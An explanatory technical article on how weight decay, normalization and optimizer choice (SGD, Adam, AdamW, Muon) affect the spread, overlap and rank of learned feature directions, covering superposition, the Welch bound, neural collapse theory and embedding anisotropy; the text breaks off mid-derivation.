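# How regularization and optimizer choice shape the spread of learned feature directions

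## What it means for feature directions to be spread out

A feature direction is a direction in a neural network's internal space along which the network represents one property of its input, such as the presence of a curve in a photograph. A trained network has many feature directions, which may be spread evenly, grouped in clusters or all point roughly the same way. The training data influence this arrangement, and so may the regularization and optimizer that engineers choose before training. Regularization biases training toward some solutions over others. Its most common form, weight decay, repeatedly shrinks the network's weights toward zero. Normalization layers, which rescale signals inside the network, can also have a regularizing effect. The optimizer is the rule that updates the weights based on the network's errors. The arrangement matters to researchers who study how networks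 work internally, because directions that are close together are hard to tell apart and a direction that appears in only one training run may be an accident of that run.

### Activations, features and overlap

Each layer of a network outputs m numbers, its activations, which form a vector in m-dimensional space. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a representation linear if every feature has its own direction and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength. For example, if a word is strongly "royal" (2) and mildly "female" (1), its vector is twice the "royal" direction plus the "female" direction. They consider it a well-supported hypothesis that real networks work this way.

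The definition of a feature is less settled. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions and tentatively favor defining features as properties for which a large enough network would reliably have a dedicated neuron. Nobody can list those properties for a large network, so researchers measure stand-ins: the average activation of each class in an image classifier, the vectors a language model assigns to words, or the rows of a weight matrix. Results for one stand-in may not hold for another.

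The usual way to compare two directions is by their overlap, which is the cosine of the angle between them. It equals their dot product when both have length one, and it is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Overlap matters because a later layer can read a feature by taking the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction. If two features have an overlap of 0.1 and only one is active, the readout for the other is a tenth of full strength when it should be zero, an error called interference.

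An m-dimensional space can hold at most m mutually perpendicular directions. A network that represents more than m features is in superposition, and some of its feature directions must overlap. This overlap can cause little interference. Elhage and colleagues note that the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Features that are rarely active also rarely interfere with one another. A nonlinear step such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can filter out some of the remaining interference.

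### Four meanings of "spread"

In a classifier with K classes, subtracting the overall average activation from each class's average leaves K vectors around a common centre. Their most even arrangement is the simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF, in which all K vectors have equal length and every pairwise cosine is −1/(K−1). For three classes the cosine is −1/2, so the vectors are 120 degrees apart. Four classes give the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and ten give angles of about 96 degrees. The squared length of the sum of K unit vectors is K + K(K−1)c, where c is their average pairwise cosine. Since a squared length cannot be negative, c cannot fall below −1/(K−1). *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement of centred class means as one of the conditions for neural collapse, a highly symmetric state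 that classifiers can approach late in training.

Low overlap is a different goal, and it matters most when there are many more vectors than dimensions. Here the sign of the cosine drops out. *Conic Frames, Cosine Measure, and Gaussian Frames* (2026) measures spread by coherence, the largest absolute cosine between any two vectors in the set. For n unit vectors in m dimensions, with n at least m, coherence can never be smaller than the Welch bound:

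√((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

The bound comes from an averaging argument. *Low coherence unit norm tight frames* (2018) gives n²/m as the minimum sum of squared dot products over all ordered pairs of vectors, including each vector paired with itself. The self-pairs contribute n, so the squared dot products of the other n(n−1) pairs must average at least (n−m)/(m(n−1)), and the largest of them cannot be below the average.

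For six vectors in three dimensions, the bound is √(3/15), about 0.447, which corresponds to an angle of 63.4 degrees. The six vectors and their opposites give twelve points on a sphere, and the vectors meet the bound when these points are the corners of a regular icosahedron. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) recall in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that real vectors can meet the bound only if n is at most m(m+1)/2, which is six in three dimensions, so seven vectors cannot meet their bound.

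When n is much larger than m, the bound approaches 1/√m. With 50,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions it is 0.0313, against a limit of 0.0316. Random directions have an average squared cosine of 1/m, which is almost the same as the optimum when vectors greatly outnumber dimensions, so an average squared cosine near 1/m is weak evidence that training arranged the directions. The largest overlaps are more informative because random sets, unlike optimal ones, contain some pairs with unusually high overlap.

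Equal angles and low overlap can conflict. Three perpendicular vectors in three-dimensional space have no overlap, while each pair of vectors in a three-class simplex ETF has a cosine of −0.5, or an absolute overlap of 0.5. A negative cosine helps a classifier because evidence for one class counts against the others, but it causes interference when someone reads out independent features with dot products.

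The third meaning is isotropy, where the vectors point equally in all directions. A simple check is to scale every vector to length one and average them. If the average is far from zero, the vectors point more to one side than the other, which is one form of anisotropy. An average near zero is necessary for isotropy but not sufficient. If half the vectors point up and half point down, they average to zero but all lie on one line.

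In the last sense, feature directions are spread out if they fill many dimensions. To measure this, researchers stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix and take its singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value σ. The square of σ is the sum of the vectors' squared components along that direction. The spectrum, or set of singular values, is flat if they are all equal. Effective rank summarizes the spectrum in one number. One common version is (Σσ²)²/Σσ⁴, which equals r when r singular values are equal and the rest are zero. Another is the exponential of the entropy of the spectrum after it is scaled to sum to 1. Some researchers subtract the mean vector first, which can change the result considerably.

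Any set that meets the Welch bound has a flat spectrum, but *Conic Frames, Cosine Measure, and Gaussian Frames* points out that a set with a flat spectrum may not meet the bound. For example, two copies of the unit vector along each axis in three dimensions give six vectors with a flat spectrum and an effective rank of 3. Each vector coincides with another, so the coherence is 1, the worst possible value. Reversing one vector in each pair makes the six sum to zero, but the coherence is still 1.

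### A triangle with an offset

A small example further shows how these meanings differ. It starts with three unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another in a horizontal plane, the simplex ETF for K = 3, and adds the same vertical offset h to each. Effective rank in the table is calculated with the formula above, without subtracting the mean.

| Offset h | Cosine after centring | Cosine from the origin | Length of average unit vector | Effective rank |
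|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.707 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.577 | 3 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.7 | 0.894 | 1.5 |

The triangle is the same in every row, so the rows can't be told apart by measuring centred class means. The vectors' arrangement around the origin, however, differs greatly between rows. With no offset, the vectors are balanced but lie in a plane. The middle offset makes them perpendicular, so they have no overlap and fill all three dimensions evenly, although they all share an upward component. At an offset of 2, the angles between them shrink to about 46 degrees and the shared vertical component dominates the spectrum. A report that a training method "spreads features out" is therefore incomplete without the measure used and the point from which angles are measured.

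### Optimizers and weight decay

Training repeats one cycle many times: run the network on a small batch of examples, compute the loss (a number for how wrong its outputs are), find the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and adjust the weights. Write w for the weights, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustment. The optimizers then differ as follows:

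- SGD (stochastic gradient descent): w ← w − ηg
- signSGD: w ← w − η sign(g)
- Adam: w ← w − η ḡ / (√v + ε)
- AdamW: w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η ḡ / (√v + ε)
- Muon: W ← W − η PQᵀ, where the momentum matrix is B = PΣQᵀ

In practice, SGD usually has momentum, which Nagwekar (2025) writes in *Towards Guided Descent* as a fraction of the previous step added to the current one. In Adam, ḡ is a running average of each weight's gradient and v is a running average of the squared gradient. Both are corrected for starting at zero, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. As a result, Kingma and Ba (2014) explain in *Adam*, multiplying all gradients by a constant leaves the step unchanged.

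If the gradient for two weights is (10, 0.1), SGD moves the first weight a hundred times as far as the second, while signSGD moves both the same distance. Adam is similar to signSGD. Without running averages, Adam's step becomes g/√g², which is the sign of the gradient g (Bernstein, Wang and colleagues, 2018, *signSGD*). Theorists therefore often analyse signSGD as a simplified Adam. Adam and signSGD are coordinate-wise optimizers, meaning they treat each weight separately, so their steps depend on the axes used to represent the weights. Rotating those axes doesn't change the step SGD takes, but it generally changes the step signSGD takes.

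For each weight matrix, Muon accumulates gradients into a momentum matrix, then replaces every nonzero singular value of that matrix with one and keeps the singular directions. A momentum matrix with singular values 10 and 0.1 thus produces an equally strong update along both directions. *Spectral Flattening Is All Muon Needs* (2026) describes the result as the closest orthogonal matrix to the momentum matrix. Real implementations only approximate it. PyTorch's documentation for *Muon* gives five Newton–Schulz iterations as the default. Equalizing the singular values of each update does not equalize those of the weight matrix, because the weight matrix is the sum of its starting value and many updates.

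In language models, Muon normally updates only the matrices in hidden layers, and AdamW updates the rest, including the input word vectors and the output matrix (Shi, Wang and Li, 2026, *MeqMuon*). Measurements of the word vectors in a "Muon-trained" model are therefore usually measurements of vectors that AdamW updated, though Muon can still affect them indirectly through the hidden layers.

*Old Optimizer, New Norm* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) shows that, without averaging, each of these rules moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest for a given step size. The rules differ in how they measure that size. Gradient descent uses Euclidean length, sign descent uses the largest change to any single weight, and updates like Muon's use the largest singular value of the change.

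Weight decay comes in two versions. The coupled version adds an L2 penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, which adds λw to the gradient before the optimizer rescales it. The decoupled version, used in AdamW, leaves the gradient alone and shrinks the weights separately, multiplying them by (1 − ηλ). Under plain SGD the two give identical steps once λ is scaled correctly, but Zhao and colleagues caution that adding momentum is enough to break the equivalence.

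Under Adam, coupled and decoupled weight decay differ greatly. Suppose two weights both equal 1, λ is 0.01, and the typical gradient is 10 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second. With coupled decay, Adam divides the decay term by about 10 for the first weight and about 0.1 for the second, so it shrinks the first by about 0.001η and the second by about 0.1η. AdamW shrinks both by 0.01η. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) proposed AdamW in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* to remove this imbalance.

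Sources name and scale weight decay differently, so values of λ from different papers can be compared only after checking which convention each paper uses. PyTorch's documentation calls Muon's decay setting an "L2 penalty", although the algorithm printed above it uses decoupled decay. The rule above multiplies the decay by the base learning rate, but Loshchilov and Hutter's older rule does not. With λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.001, the older rule shrinks the weights by 10 percent per step before any schedule applies, and the newer one shrinks them by 0.01 percent.

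### Normalization layers, privileged bases and sparse autoencoders

Batch normalization normalizes each coordinate separately, subtracting its mean across the batch and dividing by its standard deviation. LayerNorm normalizes each activation vector separately, subtracting the mean of the vector's entries and dividing by their standard deviation. RMSNorm also works on each vector separately, but it divides by the root mean square of the entries without subtracting the mean. All three methods usually then multiply each coordinate by a learned scale, and batch normalization and LayerNorm usually add a learned shift too.

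The three normalization methods treat the offset in the triangle example differently. Batch normalization subtracts it if the three classes are equally common in the batch, though the learned shift can put an offset back. LayerNorm removes only the part of an offset that is equal in every coordinate. RMSNorm rescales every vector to length √m without removing any of the offset, so before the learned scale is applied, vectors differ only in direction.

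A privileged basis is a set of coordinate axes that the architecture or the training method treats as special. ReLU creates one by acting on each coordinate separately, which can encourage features to line up with single neurons. Elhage and colleagues contrast this with word embeddings, which can undergo any invertible linear transformation without changing what the network computes, as long as the next layer's weights undo it. That argument applies only to the architecture, and a coordinate-wise optimizer can still single out axes.

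A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that researchers train on the activations of the network they are studying. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, which usually has many more entries than the activation space has dimensions. Training balances accurate reconstruction against using few entries at once. Researchers use the dictionary entries as estimates of the feature directions, but the entries also depend on the SAE's size, settings and random initialization.

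### Implicit bias

A large network can often fit its training data in many different ways. A training method's implicit bias is its tendency to favour a particular kind of solution among those that fit equally well.

A model with two weights, a and b, and a single requirement, 2a + b = 5, fits perfectly at every point on that line. If both weights start at zero and the loss is the squared error, the gradient always points along (2, 1), so gradient descent moves in that direction and stops at a = 2, b = 1, the solution closest to the origin. Sign descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step and, with a shrinking learning rate, settles at a = b = 5/3, the solution with the smallest maximum weight.

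The same example shows how the optimizer can change the singular-value spectrum if a and b are the diagonal entries of a two-by-two matrix with zeros elsewhere. Gradient descent ends with singular values 2 and 1, an effective rank of about 1.5, while Muon ends with two singular values of 5/3, an effective rank of 2. Sign descent matches Muon here only because the gradient matrix is diagonal. The gradient descent and Muon matrices both fit the data perfectly and have the same loss.

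An L2 penalty instead changes the loss, so the solutions no longer tie. In the example, a small penalty puts the minimum close to a = 2, b = 1, whichever optimizer is used. AdamW's weight decay does not fit either description neatly. Loshchilov and Hutter prove that when an optimizer rescales coordinates unequally, no L2 coefficient reproduces the steps of decoupled decay. A theorem about the minimum of an L2-penalized loss therefore does not automatically apply to a network trained with AdamW.

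## Theory: which arrangements a regularized loss rewards

One way to study regularization is to ignore the optimizer and ask which arrangement of vectors minimizes a penalized loss. Most results are for classifiers and use the last layer's class means as a proxy for feature directions. Spread here means the cosines between class means and, in deeper networks, the number of dimensions they span.

### Neural collapse

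This line of theory began with an experiment. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 image classifiers with three types of architecture on seven datasets. They kept training long after the networks had classified almost every training image correctly, and four properties emerged in the last layer:

- Within-class collapse (NC1): the activations of all training images in a class converge to their class mean.
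- Simplex arrangement (NC2): the class means, after centring, approach a simplex ETF.
- Self-duality (NC3): the classifier's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's centred mean, with the same scale factor for every class.
- Nearest-centre decisions (NC4): the network picks the class whose mean is closest to the activation vector.

All 480 networks used cross-entropy loss, SGD with momentum, and weight decay, so the experiment could not show which of these ingredients mattered.

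### The unconstrained feature model

A deep network is hard to analyse because each activation depends on every earlier weight. In *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020) proposed a simpler model that drops everything before the last layer and treats each training example's activation vector as a free variable. The justification is that a large enough network can produce almost any set of activations.

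Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, added L2 penalties to this model. Suppose there are K classes with n examples each. Write h for the vector of one example and w_k for the classifier's weight vector for class k, so that the example's score for class k is w_k·h. Cross-entropy turns the scores into probabilities proportional to their exponentials and charges minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. Leaving out the bias term, the quantity to minimize is

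average cross-entropy + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖²

where ‖W‖² is the total squared length of the K weight vectors and ‖H‖² is that of the Kn example vectors.

Ordinary weight decay penalizes the earlier layers' weights, but Zhu and colleagues penalize the activations instead, arguing that small weights keep activations small. This is true for bounded inputs, but it does not make the two penalties equivalent. They prove that every minimum under their penalty has the properties of neural collapse, provided that the classes are equally common and there are at least as many dimensions as classes.

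### Why the simplex has the lowest loss

The shortest proof uses Jensen's inequality, an approach that Pan and Cao (2023) credit to Lu and Steinerberger in *Towards Understanding Neural Collapse*. An example's lead over a wrong class is its score for the correct class minus its score for the wrong one.

1. The cross-entropy of one example is log(1 + Σe^(−lead)), summed over the K−1 wrong classes. The exponential is convex, so for a given average lead the loss is lowest when all the leads are equal. The resulting expression, log(1 + (K−1)e^(−m)), is convex in the lead m, so the average loss is lowest when every example has the same lead.
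2. An example's average lead is K/(K−1) times (w_k − w̄)·h, where w̄ is the mean of the weight vectors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of this over the training set is at most ‖W‖‖H‖/((K−1)√n). Reaching that limit requires w̄ = 0 and every h in class k to be the same positive multiple of w_k.
3. These conditions fix the geometry. All examples of a class share one vector, which lines up with the class's weight vector. Equal leads mean that w_k·w_j is the same for every j other than k. Since the weight vectors sum to zero, ‖w_k‖² = −(K−1)w_k·w_j, so all of them have equal length and every cosine is −1/(K−1). With equal lengths, the highest score also belongs to the nearest class mean.

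Only the scale remains. For a given product ‖W‖‖H‖, the two penalties add up to at least √(λ_Wλ_H)‖W‖‖H‖, which leaves a problem in one variable:

minimize log(1 + (K−1)e^(−m)) + Λm, with Λ = (K−1)√(nλ_Wλ_H)

Setting the derivative to zero shows that, at the optimum, the total probability assigned to wrong classes equals Λ. With ten classes, 100 examples per class and both penalties at 0.0005, Λ is 0.045, so the correct class gets a probability of 95.5 percent and a lead of 5.25. Penalties a tenth as strong raise these to 99.55 percent and 7.60. The cosines are −1/9 in both cases. Once both penalties reach 0.01, the loss is lowest when every vector is zero. In this model, stronger weight decay shortens the vectors without widening the angles between them.

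### What the penalty adds

All the repulsion between classes in this model comes from cross-entropy, since the L2 penalty depends only on the vectors' lengths, not their angles. But without the penalty the loss has no minimum, because any arrangement that classifies every example correctly can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero as its vectors grow longer. Because the penalty increases with length, the regularized loss favours the arrangement with the largest lead for its length.

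Gradient descent can lead to the same arrangement without a penalty. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2021) studies the unpenalized model under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the total loss falls below log 2, every example is classified correctly and the vectors grow without limit. Ji and colleagues prove that the vectors' directions can settle only at stationary points of the problem of finding the smallest total squared length that gives every example a lead of at least 1. The simplex ETF is the best solution to that problem.

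Other stationary points exist. For example, with four classes, two pairs of opposite vectors at right angles to each other classify everything correctly, and the gradient lengthens them without changing their directions. But for the same total squared length, the simplex's smallest lead is a third larger. Ji and colleagues show that for every such inferior arrangement, some small change of direction lowers the loss, so a slight disturbance is enough to move training away from it.

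They also trained a ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs without weight decay, and every measure moved toward collapse. Their plots use the logarithm of the logarithm of training time, a scale suited to very slow change. Zhao and colleagues do not rule out eventual collapse without decay, but argue from their own experiments that decay is essential for it in runs of practical length.

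Weight decay may also matter because real training stops short of the exact minimum. Pan and Cao show that if the vectors' lengths are bounded and the cross-entropy is close to the best possible within those bounds, most pairs of classes have cosines not far above −1/(K−1). The permitted error shrinks only with the sixth root of the remaining loss gap, so halving it takes a 64-fold reduction in the gap. The error bound also grows exponentially with the number of classes multiplied by the bounds on length, so shorter vectors come with a stronger guarantee. This is a worst-case limit and does not predict how far a typical network will be from a simplex. (A related bound covers batch normalization.)

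### From free features to whole networks

The free-feature model does not include the training data, and its optimum is the same whether the labels are meaningful or random. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues, 2024) instead analyses all the layers of a network trained with squared loss. The network must end with at least two linear layers, with no ReLU or other nonlinear step between them.

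The proof relies on weight decay matching these final layers to one another. During training, the mismatch between W_(l+1)ᵀW_(l+1) and W_lW_lᵀ for neighbouring layers shrinks exponentially, with a time constant proportional to 1/λ. Once they match, a layer produces no activity in directions that the next layer maps to zero. Two images with the same output must therefore have the same activations just before the last layer, so if the network fits the labels closely, the activations for each class collapse to a point.

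Jacot and colleagues prove that gradient descent with weight decay reaches this within-class collapse, but under demanding conditions. The first layer needs at least as many neurons as there are training examples (50,000 for CIFAR-10), and no later layer can be wider than the one before it. The activation function must be smooth with a slope that never reaches zero, which excludes ReLU. The initialization must satisfy a special condition, and both the learning rate and the penalty must be small.

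Evenly spread class means require further conditions. In a stack of L matched linear layers, the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero singular value in each layer is the Lth root of that ratio for the whole stack. A ratio of 16 for the stack becomes 2 per layer with four layers and 1.19 with sixteen. Adding layers therefore makes the last weight matrix and the class means nearly orthogonal, as long as the ratio for the whole stack stays bounded. Jacot and colleagues prove that it is bounded at global minima and give a related argument for solutions that remain stable at large learning rates, but they do not prove that gradient descent reaches such solutions in general. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, class means became more nearly orthogonal as the number of linear layers grew.

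This theorem's target is a set of perpendicular class means rather than a simplex ETF because the network has no bias terms to absorb a shared offset. The two arrangements differ only by such an offset, as in the middle row of the triangle table.

### The dispute over low-rank bias

Penalizing several nonlinear layers can change which arrangement is best. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, moved the free features several layers below the output, placed a ReLU between successive weight matrices and penalized every matrix. In this model, neural collapse is usually no longer optimal under squared loss.

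An L2 penalty on many layers acts like a penalty on each dimension in use. When a matrix is the product of L penalized factors, the penalty for producing a singular value σ is smallest when each factor has a singular value of σ^(1/L), and this minimum is proportional to Lσ^(2/L). With two factors, two singular values of 1 incur the same penalty as a single singular value of 2. With four factors, the pair incurs 1.41 times the penalty of the single value. As L grows, σ^(2/L) approaches 1 for every nonzero σ, so the total penalty becomes nearly proportional to the number of nonzero singular values, which is the matrix's rank.

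Súkeník and colleagues found an arrangement with a lower regularized loss by treating each class as a pair of points. Five points form ten pairs, enough for ten classes. In the intermediate layers, the vector for the class {1, 2} has equal positive entries in positions 1 and 2 and zeros elsewhere. The ten class vectors then span only five dimensions, but the network must still produce ten independent outputs.

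The last ReLU makes this possible. One neuron can add the entries in positions 3, 4 and 5 and subtract those in positions 1 and 2. If the positive entries equal 1, the result is −2 for class {1, 2}, 0 for classes that share one point with it and 2 for classes that share none. ReLU then turns the −2 into 0. With ten such neurons, one for each pair, the ten classes have linearly independent vectors.

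The arrangement is much less even than a simplex, as a calculation for ten classes shows:

| Arrangement of ten classes | Cosines from the origin | Cosines after centring | Rank before centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex ETF | −0.11 with all nine others | −0.11 with all nine others | 9 |
| Perpendicular vectors | 0 with all nine others | −0.11 with all nine others | 10 |
| Pairs of five points | 0.5 with six, 0 with three | 0.17 with six, −0.67 with three | 5 |

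The average cosine after centring is −0.11 in every row, so it cannot reveal the difference.

Súkeník and colleagues prove that the pair arrangement has a lower penalized loss than collapse when there are at least four layers and six classes, or three layers and ten classes. With four or more layers, its relative advantage grows with the number of classes. Only the even spread of the class means stops being optimal, because they also prove that within-class collapse, which reduces rank too, remains optimal in the last layer. *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias* (2024) recounts that researchers have observed within-class collapse even in intermediate layers, which is consistent with this proof.

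The low-rank solutions also appear in trained networks. Súkeník and colleagues attached five fully connected layers to a ResNet20 and trained the whole network with ordinary weight decay. In the third added layer, the class means had rank 8 or 9 on CIFAR-10 and 5 to 7 on MNIST, whereas collapse would give 10. The decay was strong, at 0.08 and 0.04, compared with at most 0.0005 in the original neural collapse experiments, although the loss and learning rate also differed. On CIFAR-10, low rank appeared only with strong decay. In the simplified model, stronger decay also produced lower rank, while wider layers made collapse more likely. Weight decay can therefore reduce the number of dimensions that class means fill, which the single-layer theory does not predict.

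Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, accept the objection and extend it to cross-entropy. They prove that the number of non-negligible singular values at the global minimum stays below a fixed bound as depth increases. They argue that collapse appears often because it is more prevalent in the loss surface than other critical points (where the gradient is zero), so training is more likely to reach it even though solutions with lower loss exist.

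In *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025), Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli prove the opposite about the optimum for different architectures. The best solutions in these networks are approximately collapsed, and they get closer to full collapse as depth grows. The theorem assumes LayerNorm and covers both cross-entropy and squared loss.

The two theorems are compatible because residual networks and transformers add each block's output to its input. A block with zero weights passes its input on unchanged, so keeping ten dimensions adds nothing to the weight penalty, whereas a plain layer needs nonzero weights for every dimension it transmits. Changing the activations also adds little to the penalty in a deep residual network. If each of L blocks makes 1/L of a change with weights proportional to 1/L, the sum of their squared weights is proportional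 to 1/L and approaches zero as L grows.

The low-rank objection also doesn't apply to the linear layers in Jacot and colleagues' theorem, but for a different reason. A linear layer cannot increase rank, so if the output has ten independent directions, every layer in the final linear stack must have at least ten. The objection is therefore strongest for plain stacks of nonlinear layers with heavy weight decay, and weakest for the residual designs that modern language models use.

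### Penalties that ask for even spread

Weight decay affects angles only indirectly, but some training methods penalize small angles directly. In *Learning towards Minimum Hyperspherical Energy*, Weiyang Liu and colleagues (2018) scale the weight vectors of a layer's neurons to length one and add a loss term that rises as any two of them get closer. One version sums 1/distance over all pairs, like the energy of equal electric charges on a sphere.

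Wang and Isola (2020) identify a similar term in contrastive learning, which trains a network to give two altered copies of an image similar activations and different images dissimilar ones. *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* separates this objective into alignment, which draws the copies together, and uniformity, which spreads all the activations over the sphere. The uniformity loss is the logarithm of the average of e^(−t‖u−v‖²) over pairs of unit vectors u and v, where t is a positive constant.

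For unit vectors, ‖u−v‖² is 2 minus twice their cosine, so each pair's contribution is a convex, increasing function of the cosine. By Jensen's inequality, K vectors again minimize the uniformity loss by forming a simplex ETF, if the space has at least K−1 dimensions. With t = 2, each pair contributes 0.0025 in a three-vector simplex, compared with 0.018 if the vectors are perpendicular.

Vectors spread out by even this explicit objective can still overlap heavily. Four unit vectors in a plane minimize the uniformity loss when they point to the corners of a square. This makes two pairs exactly opposite, so the coherence is 1. Placing the vectors at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees lowers the coherence to 0.71 but leaves them all in one half of the plane. Liu and colleagues' 2018 paper includes a variant that also discourages opposite pairs by adding the opposite of every vector to the set before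 computing the energy.

In the single-layer model, changing the L2 coefficient for weight decay does not change the angles between feature vectors. Strengthening an explicit uniformity penalty, however, pushes vectors apart even where the rest of the objective favours keeping them close, as it might for two breeds of dog.

### Limits of results about optima

A theorem about the lowest loss does not show that training will reach it. Zhu and colleagues tried to address this by proving that, with more dimensions than classes, every stationary point of their penalized model is either a simplex solution or a saddle point with a downhill direction. They concluded that collapse does not depend on the training algorithm, and observed it in ResNet18 networks trained with SGD, Adam and L-BFGS, which also estimates the curvature of the loss.

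That conclusion does not cover AdamW, and Zhao and colleagues found that networks trained with it do not collapse. Even gradient descent on the penalized loss can fail to reach the optimum when the network has several layers. In Súkeník and colleagues' simplified model, wide networks tended to collapse even though the low-rank arrangement had a lower loss.

The theorems also reveal little about features other than classes. They assume that each example belongs to exactly one class and that all classes are equally common, whereas a sentence can have many properties at once, most of them rare. Most of the theorems also require enough dimensions for a simplex, but a language model has far more possible next words than dimensions. *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2023) treats this case with a different target arrangement. Complete within-class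 collapse would also remove every other feature from the last layer's activations on the training data. If all pictures of cars share one vector, that vector cannot encode which cars are red. The theory therefore gives no angle between "red" and "car", and an account of how such features spread has to come from other models or from measurement.

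## Theory: how each optimizer's update moves the arrangement

When several arrangements of vectors have the same loss, the optimizer determines which one training reaches. Adding the same vector to every output vector leaves a network's predictions unchanged, and so does rotating the hidden coordinates between two weight matrices. The shift changes the cosines between output vectors, measured from the origin. The rotation changes no cosines, but an optimizer whose steps depend on the choice of axes can reach a different weight matrix, with a flatter or steeper singular-value spectrum. In this section, spread therefore means isotropy and overlap for output vectors, and effective rank for weight matrices.

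### Output gradients that add to zero

The output vectors w_k are a classifier's weight vectors or, in a language model, one vector per token. As before, the scores are w_k·h, and softmax turns them into probabilities p_k. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to w_k is

(p_k − 1)h for the correct class, and p_k h for every other class.

The probabilities sum to 1, so the K gradients add up to (1 − 1)h = 0. This is true for every example, and therefore every batch, whatever network produced h.

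The cancellation follows from a symmetry. Adding a vector c to every w_k adds the same number, c·h, to every score, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The loss is flat along these directions, so the gradient has no component in them. *Noether's Learning Dynamics* (2021) lists this as a translation symmetry of the parameters just before a softmax. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) uses such symmetries to work out how certain combinations of weights evolve under weight decay and momentum.

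The gradients of the output vectors sum to zero, and plain SGD multiplies them all by the same learning rate, so the mean of the vectors stays at its initial value. Momentum alone doesn't change this, because its weighted sums of past gradients also total zero across the vectors. Weight decay multiplies every vector by (1 − ηλ) at each step, so the mean shrinks by the same factor. With a learning rate η of 0.1 and a decay λ of 0.0005, the mean halves in about 13,900 steps.

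Zhao and colleagues prove that the mean shrinks exponentially under both versions of weight decay, but the rates differ once momentum enters. Decoupled decay keeps the rate above. Coupled decay feeds the decay term into the momentum, and the mean m then follows

m_(t+1) = (1 + β − ηλ)m_t − βm_(t−1),

where β is the momentum coefficient. For small ηλ, this shrinks the mean by a fraction of about ηλ/(1 − β) per step. With β = 0.9 the decay is ten times as fast, and the mean halves in about 1,400 steps.

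### How Adam moves the mean

Suppose h = 1 and the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the first class is correct, the gradients are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which sum to zero. Sign descent keeps only the signs, so it moves the first output vector up by η and the other two down by η. The mean drops by η/3. With K classes it drops by (K − 2)η/K, which is almost a full step when K is large.

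Adam breaks the cancellation less crudely, by dividing each gradient entry by the square root of a running average of its past squares. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) reports that in language models, where some tokens are thousands of times as common as others, this average grows roughly in proportion to a token's frequency. Linear fits accounted for 85 percent of the variance on average. A token that is 10,000 times rarer therefore takes steps about 100 times larger for the same gradient. A rare token is almost never the correct next token, so most of its gradients push its embedding away from h, and Adam magnifies those pushes.

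This revises an earlier explanation by Biś and colleagues, called the common enemy effect, in which every token except the correct one moves away from h at each position. Under SGD, the pull on the correct token exactly balances those pushes, so the effect cannot shift the mean unless the tokens have unequal step sizes. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk tested this by training the embeddings of 125-million-parameter language models using SGD with momentum. The length of the mean embedding was 1 to 2 percent of the embeddings' average length, compared with at least two-thirds under Adam.

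The algebra shows that Adam can move the mean, but not how far. If h pointed in unrelated directions from one step to the next, the shifts would largely cancel, so a large drift requires activations that share some direction over many steps. The derivation does not establish that they do, and it covers only gradients that reach the vectors through the output layer. Many language models use one matrix for both input and output, and the gradients from the input side need not add to zero. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that this is why some shift remains even with Coupled Adam, their modified optimizer, which restores the cancellation by averaging the squared-gradient record over all tokens.

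Muon would preserve the mean of the output matrix's rows if it updated that matrix. When the rows of the momentum matrix PΣQᵀ add to zero, every column of P also adds to zero, and so do the rows of the update PQᵀ. In practice, AdamW usually updates the output matrix. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (Lau and Su, 2026) proposes replacements for AdamW on this matrix, including versions that remove any shift common to all rows from each update. These versions reduced the growth of the output scores during pre-training of a model in the style of Gemma 3 1B.

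### Sign descent and neural collapse

Zhao and colleagues test for neural collapse by summing the output vectors. In a collapsed network, the output vectors line up with the centred class means, which add to zero, so the output vectors must also add to zero. Their measure is the squared length of that sum divided by K. To analyse sign descent, they fix the activations at a simplex ETF with one example per class and train only the K-by-K output matrix W, starting from zero.

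In this setting, the gradient is always negative on the diagonal of W and positive everywhere else. Its sign is therefore J − 2I at every step, where I is the identity matrix and J the matrix of ones. With decoupled decay, the update is

W ← (1 − ηλ)W + η(2I − J),

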